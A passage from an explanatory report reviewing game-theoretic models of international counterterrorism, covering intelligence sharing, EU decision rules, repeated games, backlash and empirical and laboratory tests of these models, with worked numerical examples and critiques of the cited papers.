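Jensen then asked whether governments would share intelligence honestly. Each government always prefers its neighbour to remain undefended, so it wants its neighbour to think the threat is small. If nobody can check their claims, a government with an alarming finding will play it down. Its neighbour knows this, so full sharing is impossible.

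The outcome changes if a government can prove what its agency has found. A government with a very low finding will show it to keep its neighbour from putting up defences. Silence then suggests a higher finding, so governments with slightly higher findings want to show theirs too, and so on up the scale until everyone shares. Jensen suggests that this case is closer to relations between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the case without proof to those between the United States and Pakistan. Even close allies may be unwilling to supply proof, since it can expose an agency's sources.

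### Four arrangements for the European Union

Gilli and Tedeschi (2022), in *European Union, transnational terrorism and the strategic choice of counterterrorism policies*, used a three-stage signalling game to compare intelligence sharing with deeper forms of cooperation. In a signalling game, a player with private information acts, and another player tries to infer that information from the action. A solution must specify what the uninformed player believes after each possible action, and those beliefs must fit how the informed player behaves.

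The game has two democratic countries and one organisation. The governments choose their defensive measures, but their proactive measures (intelligence work and covert missions) are already fixed because they take a long time to plan. Gilli and Tedeschi explain that proactive work makes a country's defences more effective, but the organisation prefers to attack countries that do more of it. The organisation doesn't fully know how much each country does, but may infer it from the government's defences. Voters also have trouble judging covert work, since they can see guards and patrols but not informants.

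A government whose voters like law-and-order measures gains support by adopting them, and may therefore defend its country more than the threat justifies. Some of the resulting attacks fall on the other country, whose citizens have no vote on the policy. Gilli and Tedeschi call defensive policies efficient when they maximise the two countries' joint welfare, which corresponds to the joint optimum in this report.

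Gilli and Tedeschi compare four arrangements. Governments can decide everything separately, or share intelligence but choose their own defences. They can also cooperate politically under a unanimity rule that gives each a veto, as European Union members do on security, or form a full political union. In the working-paper version, *European Union and Transnational Terrorism. A Normative Analysis of Strategic Spillovers* (2020), they call full union the first-best solution. Their main finding is that sharing intelligence makes efficient defence more likely than unanimous political cooperation does.

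They describe this as a second-best result and attribute it to the unanimity rule, which can produce too much defence. Greater cooperation therefore doesn't steadily bring policy closer to the joint optimum. They make an exception for countries where public opinion is overwhelmingly for or against law-and-order policies.

The 2020 paper ranked the same four arrangements in the same order and also called the result a case of second-best theory. The main finding therefore did not change over two years of revision. But both papers use the same model, so their agreement is not independent support for the finding.

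### How a veto can produce too much defence

A simpler invented game can reproduce this ranking. It keeps the voters and the difference in information but leaves out the attacks that covert work attracts. The organisation chooses its target as in Jensen's model. Defence costs 60 and stops an attack completely. The damage from a successful attack is either 40 or 160, with equal probability. Country 1's agency knows which amount it will be, while Country 2 knows only the probabilities.

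At the joint optimum, both countries defend themselves against the strong threat, with a combined loss of 120, and neither defends itself against the weak one, with a combined loss of 40. The average is 80. Suppose a government gains political support worth 50 from having guards if its voters like them. Under the unanimity rule, both countries start with guards and keep them unless both governments vote to remove them. The table shows the two countries' average combined loss, without counting political support as a benefit.

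| | Neither country's voters like guards | Only Country 1's voters like guards | Both countries' voters like guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| Shared intelligence | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| Unanimous decisions | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Full union | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The middle column matches Gilli and Tedeschi's ranking. Country 1's government defends itself even against the weak threat, because guards have a net cost of only 10 once the political support they bring is counted. This makes Country 2 the easy target. Without intelligence, Country 2 expects damage of 100 and defends itself too. With shared intelligence, it knows when the threat is weak and accepts damage of 40 instead of spending 60 on guards. Under the unanimity rule, it must keep its guards even then, because Country 1 vetoes the removal of guards in both countries.

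If neither electorate likes guards, unanimity works as well as sharing intelligence. Country 1's government votes to remove the guards only when the threat is weak, so Country 2 can learn from the vote whether it is. If Country 1's voters like guards, its government votes to keep them whatever the threat, and Country 2 learns nothing from the vote. If both electorates like guards, both governments always want them, and only full union makes a difference. Only full union makes a difference, too, if both electorates strongly oppose guards, because neither government would post any under the first three arrangements. This fits the exception for one-sided public opinion.

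Requiring unanimity can also hide information when everyone wants the same result. Gilli and Tedeschi's 2020 paper cites Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), about juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who reasons this way may treat the others' votes as evidence of guilt and ignore private doubts. If several jurors do so, the jury may convict an innocent person.

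### What the ranking depends on

In the invented game, the ranking depends on what happens when the governments disagree. Suppose the countries start without guards and need a unanimous vote to introduce them. In the middle column, Country 2's government refuses, because on average it would lose 50 without guards and 60 with them. Neither country ever has guards, and the average loss is 100, lower than the 110 under shared intelligence. A veto keeps the existing policy in place, so unanimity leads to too much defence only if the countries start with strong defence. Otherwise, the risk is too little defence against a strong threat.

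The comparison also depends on why voters like guards. If they overestimate how much safety guards provide, the political support they give in return doesn't benefit the country, and it is correct to leave it out of the table. But guards may reassure people, which has some value. If Country 1's voters gain 50 from this reassurance, the losses in the middle column fall to 70 for separate decisions, 60 for shared intelligence and 70 for unanimity with guards already in place. The loss stays at 100 if guards need a unanimous vote, so that rule becomes the worst instead of second only to full union. Shared intelligence still leads to a smaller loss than unanimity with guards already in place.

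Full union ranks first because the union's government is assumed to minimise the two countries' combined loss. A real government would have to win elections, and if posting guards gained it support worth 50 in each country, it would post them against the weak threat too. The guards would cost 120 but bring 100 in support, and the net cost of 20 is less than the 40 it would otherwise lose. The union's average loss would then be 120, the same as under every other arrangement.

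Shared intelligence has the advantage only if governments share it truthfully. In the invented game, Country 1 has no reason to lie, because its guards stop every attack. If the guards sometimes failed, Country 1 would prefer Country 2 to stay undefended and attract the attack, so it would always report a weak threat. Country 2 would learn to ignore the reports, and the outcome would be the same as with separate decisions. This ranking therefore also depends on Jensen's conditions for honest sharing, which are proof or a high level of trust.

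Gilli and Tedeschi treat the amount of intelligence work as fixed. Over a longer period, however, a government that receives its partner's intelligence has less reason to pay for its own and may free-ride on the partner's agencies as it would on the partner's raids. Covert work also attracts attacks in their model, which gives each government another reason to leave that work to its partner. An agreement to share intelligence would then need to specify how much each country must collect.

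## Games over many periods, when the organisation can rebuild

The games described so far end after a single round of attacks, so the organisation never uses what it gains from them. In reality, a successful attack may bring it recruits and money, and a government that weakens it this year faces a weaker enemy next year. In their 2007 slides, Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman allow for both effects by repeating their two-stage game over many periods.

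### How the threat carries over

As before, each period begins with raids that cut the organisation's resources to R. Then the countries choose their defences and the organisation divides its attacks. The formula for expected damage is unchanged, but actual damage is now random and follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen in a given time. If expected damage in a country is 0.13, for instance, the country suffers no damage in about 88 per cent of periods and one unit in about 11 per cent.

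The organisation starts the next period with

R + ρD,

where D is the total damage it actually did and ρ is what it gains from each unit of damage. All of R carries over, including the part it sent against the countries. Resources in this game are therefore more like training camps and experienced members than explosives, because attacks don't use them up.

Expected total damage is √(CR), where C is again the sum of P/v over all countries, so an organisation with four times the resources attracts only twice as many recruits. Raids, by contrast, destroy a roughly constant fraction of whatever it has. As a result, a weak organisation tends to grow and a strong one to shrink. On average, gains and losses balance when

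R = Cρ² / (exp(εx) − 1)²,

where x is the countries' total proactive effort. This formula is not on the slides, but it follows from their equations and helps to explain their simulations.

### Coexistence, defeat and victory

Three of the simulations have two identical countries and an organisation that starts with resources of 0.05. In all three, P and γ are 1, b is 0.35 and ρ is 0.01. In the first, v is 1 and ε is 0.1, and the organisation and the countries coexist for the 500 periods shown. When v is 3 instead, the countries defeat the organisation. Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman conclude that the organisation defeats the countries when v stays at 1 but ε is 0.01, which makes raids a tenth as effective.

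The last three rows of the table come from solving the equations.

| | First run | Damage valued at 3 | Raids a tenth as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's description | Coexistence | Organisation defeated | Countries defeated |
| Resources at which gains and losses balance | 0.038 | 0.013 | 3.8 |
| Expected damage per country at that level | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Chance that the organisation then never does damage again | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 12 | Practically none |

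The balance is above zero even in the second run, so the organisation's defeat there is partly due to luck. At that level it does a unit of damage about once every eleven periods. If it goes much longer without a success, its resources shrink by about 7 per cent a period, which makes the next success less likely. The organisation would eventually be defeated in the same way in the first run, but there it does a unit of damage about once every four periods and could easily last for thousands of periods.

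The "victory" in the third run is coexistence on much worse terms. The organisation's resources level off at about 75 times their starting value, and each country suffers about ten times as much damage as in the first run. Countries in the model cannot collapse or surrender.

Defeating the organisation also depends on b, the private benefit of taking part. In the first run, each country's effort is about 0.36, and 0.35 of that comes from the private benefit, so the countries keep raiding even when little of the organisation is left. If b were zero, they would reduce their effort as the threat faded, and the organisation would always eventually succeed again.

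### Small changes that build up

Some changes that have little effect in one period have large effects over many. Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman repeated the experiments from their two-country example, in which Country 2 is twice as powerful as Country 1, and averaged the results over many simulations. The slides don't give the starting resources for these runs, so the next table compares percentage changes instead of levels.

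| Change in Country 2 | Effect on damage in Country 1, one period | Effect on damage in Country 1, repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Raids become five times as costly (γ from 1 to 5) | +1% | +54% |
| Private benefit rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | −2% | −52% |
| Value placed on damage rises from 1 to 5 | +46% | +15% |

In the first two rows, Country 2's effort changes a lot, but one period of raids removes only a few per cent of the organisation's resources. Over many periods, these differences add up.

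The last row concerns deflection. When Country 2 becomes more sensitive to damage, attacks still shift to Country 1, but the organisation does less damage overall and so gains fewer recruits. Its smaller size offsets part of Country 1's loss. A study that measured deflection immediately after a country strengthened its defences could therefore overstate the lasting harm to its neighbours.

Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman also repeated the game with five countries whose private benefits range from 0.1 down to −1. Only the first two cooperate at the start. The third and fourth join as the organisation grows, and by period 20 the group has four members. With ε at 0.1, as in the one-period version, the third country joins when the organisation's resources pass about 21 and the fourth when they pass about 142.

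This run must assume that the organisation gains far more from success than in the other runs. With ρ at 0.01, the organisation would shrink from the start. To reach the level at which the fourth country joins, it has to gain about 0.7 from each unit of damage. The fourth country considers only the current period, so it joins very late, when the organisation is already several times as strong as at the start.

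### Would governments ignore the future?

Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman claim that this short-sighted behaviour is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. According to their Proposition 8, the organisation spends everything in each period as though it were the last, and every country chooses the same measures as in the one-period game. They say this holds if damage follows a Poisson distribution, but the slides contain no proof. The abstract of the 2011 article, *A strategic analysis of the war against transnational terrorism*, describes only the two-stage game.

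The claim is reasonable for the organisation. It can save resources for later but gains nothing by doing so, because the resources it uses carry over too. The Poisson assumption also means that the probability distribution of total damage depends only on its expected value, however the organisation divides its attacks. The division with the most expected damage in the current period therefore also gives the organisation the best prospects in later periods.

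Proposition 8 can hold only if governments put no weight on later periods, perhaps because each expects to lose office before the next one. In the one-period equilibrium, each member country raids until the last unit of effort costs exactly what it saves in that period. But this unit also leaves the organisation weaker in the next period, and the slides show that every country is worse off when the organisation starts out stronger. A country that counted this later saving would raid more.

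The omission is large. In the first run, at the level where gains and losses balance, an extra unit of effort saves a country about twice as much over two periods as over one. Over a long horizon, it saves about 28 times the one-period amount if every period counts equally, and about 12 times if each period counts 5 per cent less than the one before. These calculations ignore chance and assume that everyone later returns to the one-period choices. A country that counted all later periods equally and could depart from the one-period rule only once would raise its effort from 0.36 to about 0.71.

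Defence is also worth more than the one-period rule implies. A country loses 1 when it suffers a unit of damage and nearly 1 more over the following periods, because the damage brings the organisation resources. A farsighted government would therefore behave almost as though v had doubled, which would make the organisation's defeat more likely. The neighbour suffers the same later loss even though it was not attacked, so guards that stop an attack benefit both countries, whereas in the one-period game they protected only the country that posted them.

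### When looking ahead makes things worse

Governments that think ahead can also do more harm. Faria and Silva (2011), in *Transnational Coordination Failures in Intertemporal Counterterrorism Games*, studied spillovers across borders and over time, comparing myopic and farsighted governments when neither kind cooperates. In the steady state, where measures and attacks have settled down, both kinds spend more than they would at the joint optimum. The farsighted governments always spend more than the myopic ones, and they also face more terrorism and violence.

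Governments could spend more and suffer more attacks if the spending does more harm abroad than good at home. In an invented example, two countries each face 10 attacks a year, each attack costs the victim 1, and spending of g costs a country g²/2. Each unit of spending prevents one attack at home this year and another next year. A myopic government counts only this year's benefit, so it chooses 1 unit. A farsighted government counts both years and chooses 2. Whether the extra spending leads to more attacks depends on how it affects the neighbour.

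| | Spending by each country | Attacks on each, if a unit causes 1.25 attacks a year on the neighbour | Total cost to each | Attacks on each, if a unit prevents 0.5 attacks a year on the neighbour | Total cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic governments | 1 | 10.5 | 11 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Farsighted governments | 2 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Joint optimum | 0 or 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

When the spillover is harmful, the best joint policy is to spend nothing, and farsighted governments end up further from it than shortsighted ones. This reproduces Faria and Silva's ranking. When the spillover is helpful, the best joint policy is to spend 3 each, and farsighted governments come closer to it. A farsighted government takes account of more of the benefits to itself but still ignores its neighbour, so it spends more in both cases. Foresight would therefore improve the outcome in Cárceles-Poveda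 and Tauman's game, where raids help every country.

*The refugee game*, by Faria, Novak and colleagues, calls countries "myopic" if they ignore each other's security efforts. A government could be myopic in this sense and still plan decades ahead.

### What steady pressure can achieve

A related question is whether a government can wear an organisation down if it keeps up the pressure. Faria and Arce (2022), in *Economics of Conflict and Terrorism*, studied this with one government and one organisation that builds up its capacity over time. The letters again have new meanings. The organisation has capacity k, which includes its people, money and weapons. It loses a fraction δ of this each period and adds new investment i, so that

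next period's capacity = (1 − δ)k + i.

Each unit of capacity brings the organisation A per period, and investing i costs i + ½ci². The term ½ci² is the cost of changing tactics quickly, since people preparing something new cannot carry out attacks in the meantime. The organisation discounts the future at a rate τ, so a higher τ means it is more impatient. Defensive measures lower A by making attacks less effective. Proactive measures raise δ, the rate at which capacity wears out.

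Over its lifetime, a unit of capacity is worth A/(τ + δ) to the organisation. It invests until the last unit costs that much, and if policy stays the same, its capacity settles at

k = (A − τ − δ) / (cδ(τ + δ)).

Either kind of measure reduces this level, and together they can bring it to zero by making A no larger than τ + δ. An impatient organisation is easier to eliminate because it puts less value on capacity that will only benefit it later.

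Faria and Arce conclude that proactive measures are more effective than defensive ones, because k falls more when δ rises than when A falls by the same amount. Suppose A is 0.3 and τ, δ and c are all 0.1, which gives a capacity of 50. Lowering A by 0.01 reduces capacity to 45, while raising δ by 0.01 reduces it to 39. But 0.01 is a tenth of δ and a thirtieth of A. Lowering A by a tenth would reduce capacity to 35, so defence does better when the two changes are proportionally equal. Which measure a government should prefer depends on what each change costs, and the model has no separate costs for the two. The model also has only one government, so it cannot show that countries do too little proactively. Faria and Arce take that point from earlier work on several countries, including Sandler and Siqueira's.

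Their other main conclusion is that attacks rise and fall in cycles that no policy can change, because they depend only on the organisation's impatience and the cost of changing tactics. This result comes from an algebraic mistake. The path of capacity depends on the roots of a quadratic equation whose constant term should be 1 + τ, but Faria and Arce have (1 + τ)c. With the correct term, the roots are 1 − δ and (1 + τ)/(1 − δ). Both are real and positive, and cycles would require complex roots. Even the equation as printed cannot produce the steady or fading cycles they describe, since its roots are complex only if c is above 1, and then the cycles grow without limit.

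The model produces no cycles because a unit of capacity is worth the same to the organisation however many it already has, so it invests the same amount every period. In the example, it adds 5 units each period, and its capacity rises from 0 to 5, 9.5 and 13.6, and then smoothly towards 50. Any fluctuation in attacks in this model would have to come from something else, such as changes in government policy.

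Faria and Arce warn that a lull may mean the organisation is preparing something new, so governments shouldn't assume that their measures have worked. This warning does not depend on the cycles. Faria and Arce note that the longest lull on record came just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that those attacks took long preparation. The vehicle attacks that Islamic State encouraged in the late 2010s needed very little preparation.

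### Whether to finish the organisation off

Faria and Arce also argue that only a government more impatient than the organisation would try to eliminate it completely. Most organisations are short-lived and most governments are not, so they expect governments to live with terrorism. This is surprising, because eliminating an enemy costs money now and pays off later, which should appeal to the patient. Their condition is also much narrower than they suggest. If γ is the government's impatience, it requires

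(1 + τ)/(1 + γ) = 1 − δ.

If τ and δ are both 0.1, the condition holds only if γ is exactly 0.222. A government with γ at 0.3 is also more impatient than the organisation but does not meet the condition.

In other models, the outcome depends on the organisation's strength. Hausken and Zhuang (2011) analysed a two-stage game in which a government divides its resources between attacking the organisation's resources and defending itself. If the organisation has few resources, the government attacks them heavily enough to deter any attack and spends nothing on defence. *Terrorists' Eradication Versus Perpetual Terror War* (2013) extends the question to a game with no final period. It distinguishes between strong eradication, in which the government's strike destroys the organisation's resources before the organisation can act, and weak eradication, in which the organisation still carries out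 an initial strike.

Striking early looks less attractive if raids bring in recruits. In Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's repeated game, only successful terrorist attacks bring in recruits, and a raid always leaves the organisation weaker. Faria and Arce (2012), in *Counterterrorism And Its Impact on Terror Support And Recruitment*, found that backlash puts a natural limit on proactive measures. For example, if each raid destroys 10 per cent of the organisation's resources but also brings it 2 new units, a raid cuts an organisation of 100 units to 92, leaves one of 20 unchanged and makes a smaller one stronger. Repeated raids therefore cannot push the organisation below 20 units.

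To get further, it would have to reduce the backlash. If each raid brought in only 1 new unit, the limit would fall to 10. This fits Faria and Arce's advice that governments should also fight an information war to change what the public thinks of their policies and of the attacks.

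## Whether attacks and governments behave as the models say

Researchers know much more about terrorist attacks than about what governments do to prevent them. ITERATE, a database that draws on newspapers and broadcasts, lists more than 12,000 transnational attacks between 1968 and 2003. Records of guards, raids and intelligence work are much less complete. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. Most tests of the models therefore look at how attacks changed after governments took visible action.

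### Metal detectors and embassy walls

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate the effects of six policies, including the introduction of airport metal detectors in January 1973. They predicted the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of every type, with an added variable that switches on when a policy begins. If hijackings stay below the prediction after that date while kidnappings stay above it, they attribute both changes to the policy.

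Sandler reports that after the detectors were introduced, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. Threats also fell, so these figures do not give the net change in incidents. But the new mix of attacks was probably worse for the victims, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings.

The pattern was similar for embassies. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three after the United States fortified its missions in October 1976, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the compounds increased.

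The evidence that metal detectors reduced hijackings is stronger than the evidence that they shifted attacks to other targets. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates research on crime prevention, classes airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada's summary says only that screening may also move terrorism elsewhere.

Both cases show that attackers respond to protection, as the models assume, but neither shows deflection between allies, because a change in the type of attack does no harm to a neighbouring country. Airports worldwide installed detectors quickly, so hijackers could not simply move to a country without them. Attacks on diplomats moved from the embassy to the street outside.

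The main objection to the method is that the estimated effect of the detectors includes the effects of everything else that changed in early 1973. The hijackers and the kidnappers may also have been different people. Many of those who hijacked American flights in the early 1980s wanted asylum in Cuba, and someone with that aim has no reason to turn to assassination. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler argue that the substitution makes sense for organised groups, because hijackings and kidnappings can both bring ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity. They also point out that hijackings and kidnappings often moved in opposite directions over the following years.

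### Shifts between countries after 2001

Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, looked for deflection between countries. Several rich countries tightened their security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so attacks might have moved to poorer ones. Enders and Sandler sorted the attacks in the ITERATE dataset by the income and region of the country where each began. They then estimated whether each group of countries saw a temporary or lasting change in attacks after September 2001, allowing for the rise of religious terrorism from late 1979 and the end of the Cold War.

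They found no general shift of attacks from rich countries to poor ones. Between the nine quarters before the attacks and the nine quarters after, the average number of attacks per quarter fell from 33.1 to 26.3 in low-income countries and rose from 5.6 to 12.9 in high-income countries. Comparing the 31 richest countries with all the others led to the same conclusion.

The one exception was attacks that killed or injured Americans. These rose by about 4.6 per quarter worldwide, and about 3.5 of the increase was in low-income countries. This still looks more like a general increase than a shift towards low-income countries, because their share of such attacks was about 70 per cent before September 2001 and 71 per cent afterwards.

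Attacks did move between regions.

| Region | Attacks per quarter, before | Attacks per quarter, after |
|---|---|---|
| Western Hemisphere | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| Africa (excluding North Africa) | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Europe | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Asia | 7.8 | 13.0 |

After allowing for the earlier changes, Enders and Sandler found a lasting rise in attacks on American targets in the Middle East. Attacks that killed or injured Americans rose there and in Asia. Enders and Sandler suggest that better security in the United States and other wealthy countries was part of the reason.

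The table only partly supports that explanation. European governments had also tightened their security, yet attacks in Europe rose. Attacks in Africa fell as steeply as those in the Western Hemisphere, although the argument does not imply that Africa became harder to attack. Few of the attacks that disappeared from the Western Hemisphere can have been in the United States. Sandler reports that it had no transnational attacks on its soil in 1998 or 2000 and only one in 1999, so new guards there could have deflected very few attacks.

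The wars that followed are another possible cause, since they created new grievances and put more Americans within reach of groups in the region. ITERATE leaves out attacks on occupying forces but includes kidnappings of foreign workers in Iraq. Enders and Sandler also note that groups operating close to home have more supporters and no guarded borders to cross, though only the borders would make this a case of deflection.

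The biggest gap in the study is its lack of data on defence. Enders and Sandler had figures for homeland security spending only for the United States, and only for a few years, so they used income as a stand-in. They argue that rich countries can afford more protection and that several of them, as prime targets, had strong reasons to buy it. This is reasonable, but using income means that the study cannot link attacks in one country to protection in another.

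The data may also miss some deflection. If tighter borders lead an organisation to attack local people at home, those attacks count as domestic and ITERATE excludes them. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler found just over three domestic attacks for every transnational one between 1970 and 2000, but more than twelve between 2005 and 2020. Nobody knows how many of these domestic attacks would have been transnational if borders had been looser.

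Attacks have not clearly shifted from rich to poor countries. This counts most against models in which every attack one country avoids must hit another. It fits more easily with Das and Roy Chowdhury's model, in which deflection depends on the organisation's costs.

### Who joined the offensive

To show that countries take too few proactive measures, a researcher would need to know how much one more raid would benefit every country the terrorists target. Researchers have instead examined which countries take part and whether some leave the work to others.

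Kattelman's *Operation Enduring Freedom* examines which countries joined the American-led campaign that began in Afghanistan in October 2001. The study covers 103 countries in 2002 and counts a country as a participant if it sent troops or let coalition forces use its territory. The strongest predictor of taking part was membership of NATO, which had just invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time. More democratic countries were less likely to join. A country's wealth, military spending and the number of al-Qaeda attacks it had recently suffered made no significant difference.

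The NATO result fits Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's idea that countries join partly for the private benefits of membership. The result for democracies is compatible with Siqueira and Sandler's account, in which voters choose reluctant leaders. But Kattelman attributes the result to voters' dislike of casualties and costs, which would hold back a democracy even if it had no allies to rely on.

The result for past attacks fits the models less well, since Bandyopadhyay and Sandler expect the organisation's favourite target to go on the offensive. Kattelman replies that the attacks of September 2001 were so exceptional that ordinary counts do not capture the threat, and that al-Qaeda had attacked too few countries for its choice of targets to explain much. The United States behaved as the models predict, but it is only one case.

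Kattelman also analysed how many troops each country sent, which averaged 83. NATO members and countries with larger economies sent more, while countries whose military spending was far below America's sent fewer. Kattelman sees this as weaker countries passing the burden to stronger ones. But weaker countries would also send fewer troops if every country contributed its fair share. Data from a single year cannot show whether they sent too little for the benefit they received or cut back because others did more.

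George and Sandler came closer to testing this in *EU Demand for Defense, 1990–2019* (2021), which estimates how European Union members respond to one another's military spending. As Faria and Arce summarise it, the countries free-ride, and their spending follows the pattern of strategic substitutes. But the study covers whole military budgets, and most of that money has little to do with terrorism.

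International agreements offer some indirect evidence. Sandler reports that hijackings and attacks on diplomats did not fall significantly after the United Nations adopted conventions and resolutions against them. Each government was responsible for enforcing the rules, and the texts had many loopholes. We would expect this result if governments wanted to benefit from enforcement without doing it themselves, although the measures might have failed even with full enforcement. Spain and France made progress together against Basque terrorism, a more local problem that they shared.

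Secrecy is the hardest problem for all this research. An apparent free rider may be supplying intelligence or freezing bank accounts, neither of which Kattelman's measure includes. Special forces carry out some of the most important raids, which governments often classify. Kattelman used a statistical method designed for data in which values below a limit are hidden, but no method can recover the missing operations. The troop figures are also ambiguous. Kattelman describes them first as contributions to Operation Enduring Freedom and later as contributions to ISAF, a separate force that in 2002 was helping to keep order in Kabul rather than pursuing al-Qaeda.

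### Reprisals against coalition members

Several models include the assumption that a country which strikes the organisation will suffer more attacks, an effect called backlash. In Rossi de Oliveira and Silva's game, stronger backlash makes the stable coalition smaller. Kattelman tested for backlash in *Assessing success of the Global War on Terror* (2020), using data on attacks by al-Qaeda and its affiliates on citizens of 53 contributing countries between 1998 and 2011. Peace Science Digest, which summarises peace research for general readers, reports that Kattelman found evidence of backlash against coalition members.

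Reprisals are difficult to separate from attacks that would have happened anyway. Al-Qaeda declared war on the United States and its allies in 1998, so many coalition members were targets before they sent any troops.

| | Attacks per year before the war | Attacks per year after it began |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that sent troops | 4 | 9 |
| Countries that did not | 1 | 3 |

After the war began, the countries that sent troops suffered six more attacks a year than the others. The gap was already three before the war, so the other three may have been reprisals. But this assumes that, without the deployment, attacks would have risen by the same number in both groups. If they would instead have risen by the same proportion, the countries that sent troops would have suffered twelve attacks a year rather than nine, and sending troops would seem to have prevented three.

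Even a good comparison would leave other explanations open. Some governments may have joined because they already expected to be attacked. Sending people to Afghanistan or Iraq also makes them easier to attack, which can increase attacks on a country's citizens even if the terrorists don't want revenge.

The cause of a change in attacks is easier to identify when the change follows a sudden event, such as the 1986 American raid on Libya, which Britain supported. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, the 1993 study by Enders and Sandler found that attacks on American and British interests jumped in the next three months and returned to their earlier average within about a year. The two countries' long history as targets does not explain a jump straight after the raid.

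Even so, the raid may have changed the timing of attacks more than their total number. Sandler suggests that groups respond to a raid by bringing forward attacks they had planned for later, then go quiet while they replace what they have used.

The evidence from Israel is less clear. According to Sandler, a 1994 study by Brophy-Baermann and Conybeare showed that Israeli retaliatory raids reduced terrorism for less than nine months. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite the same study as an example of backlash. Either way, the effect was temporary, whereas the coalition models treat backlash as a fixed cost of membership.

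### Choices in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and observe every choice. Kass, Fatas and colleagues (2014), in *The UN in the lab*, had 142 students play the three-way game from *Counterterrorism*. They used Sandler's payoffs but added 7 tokens to each to avoid zeros and negative amounts. Each player got 9 tokens if both took proactive measures, 7 if neither did anything and 5 if both defended themselves.

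The students played 20 rounds with the same partner. In the 21st round they had a new partner, and all payoffs were ten times as large.

Proactive measures cost 6 tokens. In the control group, a player who chose them paid the whole cost. In the other groups, the partner automatically paid 1, 2 or 3 of the 6 tokens. Defence remained each player's best choice in every group, whatever the partner did, but cost sharing reduced its advantage.

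| Tokens paid by the partner | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing defence over proactive measures | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Proactive choices, rounds 1–20 | 56% | 54% | 72% | 89% |
| Proactive choices, round 21 | 26% | 11% | 39% | 69% |
| Defensive choices, round 21 | 68% | 78% | 61% | 31% |

While they had the same partner, the students cooperated much more than the theory predicts. Strictly, it predicts defence in all 20 rounds, because the students knew when the partnership would end. Round 21 is closer to the single game in the theory, and in that round two thirds of the control group chose defence and no pair in the group took proactive measures together.

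Only the largest cost share clearly increased proactive choices in round 21. The lower figure when the partner paid 1 token may be due to chance. Kass and colleagues conclude that a small cost share is mostly symbolic, while a large one can make cooperation common without changing the equilibrium.

Part of the reason may be that cost sharing reduces what a player gives up to help the partner. If the partner is taking proactive measures, a player in the control group who does the same instead of defending gives up 4 tokens, and the partner gains 8. When the partner pays half the cost, the player gives up only 1 token, and the partner gains 5. Even people who care only a little about their partner might then cooperate. Sharing also reduces the risk of being exploited, since the lowest payoff from a proactive choice rises from 1 token to 4.

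The control group's results came from an earlier experiment by Arce, Bakshi and colleagues (2011), reported in *Counterterrorism strategies in the lab*. Comparisons with that group are less reliable because the two experiments may have differed in other ways. This problem does not affect the comparison between partners who paid 2 tokens and partners who paid 3, which also showed a significant difference in round 21.

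Arce and colleagues also tested a version in which attacks succeeded only some of the time but the average payoffs were the same. Students chose proactive measures less often in this version and became more self-interested as they gained experience. Governments never know exactly what a raid will achieve, so the version with fixed payoffs may overstate how easily they cooperate.

Other experiments give more mixed results. Kass and colleagues report that Cadigan and Schmitt (2010) let players buy protection that harmed others, and that players bought less than the theory predicted. This goes against the usual claim that countries defend themselves too much. Colombier and others (2011) let players reward or punish one another, which increased contributions to joint action, much as compulsory cost sharing did. Andreoni and Varian (1999) found that players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated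 when they could first offer to pay each other to do so. These payments resemble the subsidies that a rich country might offer a host.

Students playing for a few dollars may not behave as governments do, since they have no voters, generals or long-standing alliances. The instructions also described countries facing terrorist attacks, which may have affected how the students thought they ought to behave. Kass and colleagues reply that every group read the same description, so it cannot explain the differences between groups. It could still have affected the overall level of cooperation.

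Two features of the experiment's design limit what its results imply for policy. The terrorist organisation is not a player, and the payoffs assume that one country's guards harm another, so the experiment can show how people behave in Sandler's dilemma but not whether governments face it. Cost sharing is also compulsory, as if a government that launched a raid could make its neighbours pay half the cost, whereas the United Nations and NATO rely on voluntary contributions to fund such work.

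Arce, Croson and Eckel (2011) argue in *Terrorism Experiments* that experiments can partly make up for the shortage of data on how governments choose their policies. They also argue that experiments are particularly useful for testing arrangements that no government has yet tried.

### Testing models by prediction

*Validating Game-Theoretic Models of Terrorism* (Bang, Basuchoudhary and Mitra, 2021) uses machine learning to choose between competing models. A machine-learning algorithm typically looks for patterns in one part of the data, and researchers then check how well those patterns predict the rest. A variable matters if it improves the predictions.

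A small change can switch a game's equilibrium. In Sandler and Arce's game, for example, the main target switches from defence to striking only when its benefit from a strike exceeds 8. A regression that fits a straight line to such data can miss the switch.

According to Faria and Arce's summary, models based on economic opportunity, development aid or ethnic tension may be of little use for predicting terrorism, and models in which more formidable targets attract more attacks did better. If "formidable" means powerful, this agrees with Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's model, in which the terrorist organisation sends more resources against powerful countries. If it means well defended, the result is hard to reconcile with any model of deflection, since defending a target should divert attacks elsewhere.

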